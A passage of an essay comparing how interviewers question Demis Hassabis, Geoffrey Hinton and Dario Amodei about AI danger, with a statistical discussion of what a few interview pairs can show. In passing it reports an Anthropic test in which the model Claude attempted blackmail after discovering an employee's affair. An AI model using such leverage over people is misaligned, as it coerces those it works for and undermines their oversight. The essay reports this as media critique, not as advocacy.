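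Perrigo also challenged Hassabis on power-seeking AI, democracy and military work. He writes about AI for a living and had interviewed Hassabis before. His interview also appeared in print, where a reporter can publish a long exchange in full, while a television correspondent with 14 minutes has to fit in the demonstrations too.

Some of Hassabis's live interviewers pressed him too. Emily Chang of Bloomberg got him to say he would support a pause under certain conditions. When Jonathan Levin asked him at Stanford about self-regulation, he described the labs as caught in a prisoners' dilemma. Hassabis usually answers at some length when interviewers ask him directly about danger, so it is hard to argue that they avoid the subject because he won't discuss it.

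At Davos, also in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, moderated a discussion between Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asked whether humanity would get through the "technological adolescence" of AI "without destroying ourselves". In the exchange published by the World Economic Forum, Amodei answered rather than Hassabis. He called it a risk that people could deal with if they worked together, and said something could go wrong if companies built AI poorly or raced so fast that there were no guardrails.

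Amodei's reputation can explain why Minton Beddoes put this question to him. He writes long essays about the dangers of AI, including one that month called *The Adolescence of Technology*, so her wording matched his subject. His job and the date can't explain her choice, because she was interviewing the head of another frontier lab at the same time.

60 Minutes allows a similar comparison, because later in 2025 it aired an Anderson Cooper report on Anthropic that was almost entirely about danger, judging from Video Highlight's summary. The report covered a test in which the company's model Claude attempted blackmail after discovering an employee's affair, the possibility of AI-designed biological weapons, and Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. It also covered critics who call Amodei an alarmist and suspect that his concern for safety is a way of selling Claude. Amodei replied that people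 can already check some of the company's safety measures, but that nobody can yet know about the future.

The published accounts of the Hassabis segment contain no such question about motives, although Google has at least as much to sell. Anthropic had made itself easier to question by publishing the blackmail test. If disclosing a problem leads to a harder interview, companies have a reason to disclose less. Interviewers could correct this by asking companies that publish little about their failures why they don't publish more.

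CBS also talked to Hinton again in April 2025, the same month as Pelley's interview with Hassabis, so these two interviews can be compared without a difference in dates. Hinton criticised Google for going back on its promise about military uses, but CBS's write-up of the Hassabis interview doesn't mention the subject. CBS's audience could therefore hear criticism of the decision from Hinton, who had left Google two years before it, but not a defence from Hassabis, who had announced it. This was unfair to viewers, and arguably to Hassabis, since he gave Perrigo a fairly serious defence that month.

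### Why the questions differ

The guest's own emphasis is the best-supported explanation. It explains why Amodei still gets questions about destruction even though he runs a lab, and it accounts for most of the difference between the Nobel Prize interviews. Journalists also normally read what a guest has said before and ask for more of it. When the BBC interviewed Bengio in 2023, its headline was about his feeling "lost" over his life's work, because that was the most striking thing he said.

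Asking guests about what they stress is reasonable in any single interview, but over many interviews it can turn small differences in emphasis into large differences in what the public thinks two people believe. A guest who talks about danger gets more questions about danger and becomes known for it, while one who talks about curing disease gets more questions about disease. Hinton and Hassabis agree that AI might escape human control, and disagree mainly about how much to trust companies and how hopeful to be. But a viewer of the two 60 Minutes segments could easily conclude that they disagree about whether AI might escape control.

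Access to the laboratory probably matters as well. Google could show 60 Minutes Project Astra and its robots, while a retired professor has nothing similar to film. CBS used Google's demonstrations even in Hinton's segment. Pelley showed robots learning to play football at the company's London lab, and told viewers that Hinton had not been involved in the project. He also showed Google's chatbot Bard turning a six-word prompt about unworn baby shoes into a story that he said left him almost speechless.

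Demonstrations take up time an interviewer could spend on questions, and they make the technology look impressive and friendly. They also give the company some influence, since a reporter who wants to come back may not want to offend it. Pelley did return to Google, but his questions to Pichai on the first visit didn't suggest that he feared losing access, and nothing in the later interview shows that he had come to fear it.

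Editing is harder to rule out. CBS published only part of what each man said, and a producer who had already decided that one segment was a warning and the other a visit to the future would keep the answers that fit. The World Economic Forum's podcast is a small example. Its producers introduced the Davos discussion with Amodei talking about the risk of destruction, then Hassabis saying, "It's for us to write, as humanity, what's going to happen next," though both men said much more on stage.

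Pelley has since lost his job at 60 Minutes. In The Interview's *Scott Pelley on His Firing and the 'Massacre' at '60 Minutes'*, he described "a thumb on the scale for the president's version of events" and a level of political influence he had not seen in 37 years at CBS News. This is a serious accusation about political coverage, but it isn't evidence that anyone interfered with a science report, so it shouldn't be used to explain the Hassabis interview.

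Pelley was deferential to both Hassabis and Hinton, so deference to famous scientists explains less of the difference between their interviews than it seems to. He called Hassabis a genius and asked Hinton when he had realised that nearly everybody else was wrong. But he left them unchallenged on different subjects, Hassabis when he said the end of disease was perhaps a decade away, and Hinton when he said chatbots have experiences like a person's. He should have asked both men for evidence.

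Research suggests that companies strongly influence which AI stories the news media cover. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the University of Oxford examined how six British news outlets covered AI. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

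Their study predates ChatGPT and covers articles, so it can't show how television interviewers treat a guest. It also shows a problem with sorting experts by employer. In 2018 Hinton worked for both Google and the University of Toronto, so it would have been correct to count him as an industry source. Five years later he had much the same expertise but was one of the industry's best-known critics. Counting employers can show that journalists rely on companies, but finding out whether they do so uncritically requires reading their questions.

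### How much two pairs can show

Two pairs of interviews are far too few to measure a general bias. The Nobel Prize interviews contain 36 questions, of which three are about danger or timing. If ten of the 36 were dealt to Hinton at random, he would get at least two of those three about 18 per cent of the time, so an impartial process would quite often produce the split that occurred. Besides, once interviewers have decided what an interview is about, many of the questions follow from that decision, so the useful sample size is the number of interviews, not questions.

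Two pairs of interviews are weak evidence that interviewers tend to ask Hinton more about danger than Hassabis. If they were equally likely to ask either man more, Hinton would be asked more in both pairs a quarter of the time. He would be asked more in all of five pairs only about 3 per cent of the time, so that result would be reasonable evidence of a tendency. But people are also more likely to notice and compare interviews that look different, and a sample chosen that way will exaggerate the difference.

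A proper study could use about 20 pairs of interviews, matched by programme and year. Researchers would work from complete transcripts, and the people classifying the questions would not know which guest had been asked them. If interviewers were equally likely to ask either guest more about danger, the outside critic would be asked more in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2 per cent of the time. If the true rate were four pairs out of five, this would happen about 80 per cent of the time. The study should also include people like Amodei, because comparing only Hinton with Hassabis can't show whether a difference is due to the guest's job or reputation.

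A small sample can still disprove a sweeping claim. Minton Beddoes's questions refute the idea that interviewers never ask the heads of AI companies about catastrophe, and Pelley's questions to Pichai refute the idea that 60 Minutes is always gentle with Google. A narrower complaint still holds. Hassabis gave his most-watched interview of spring 2025 in April, two months after Google dropped its promise on weapons, and the published version included no question about what his company would give up to make AI safer.
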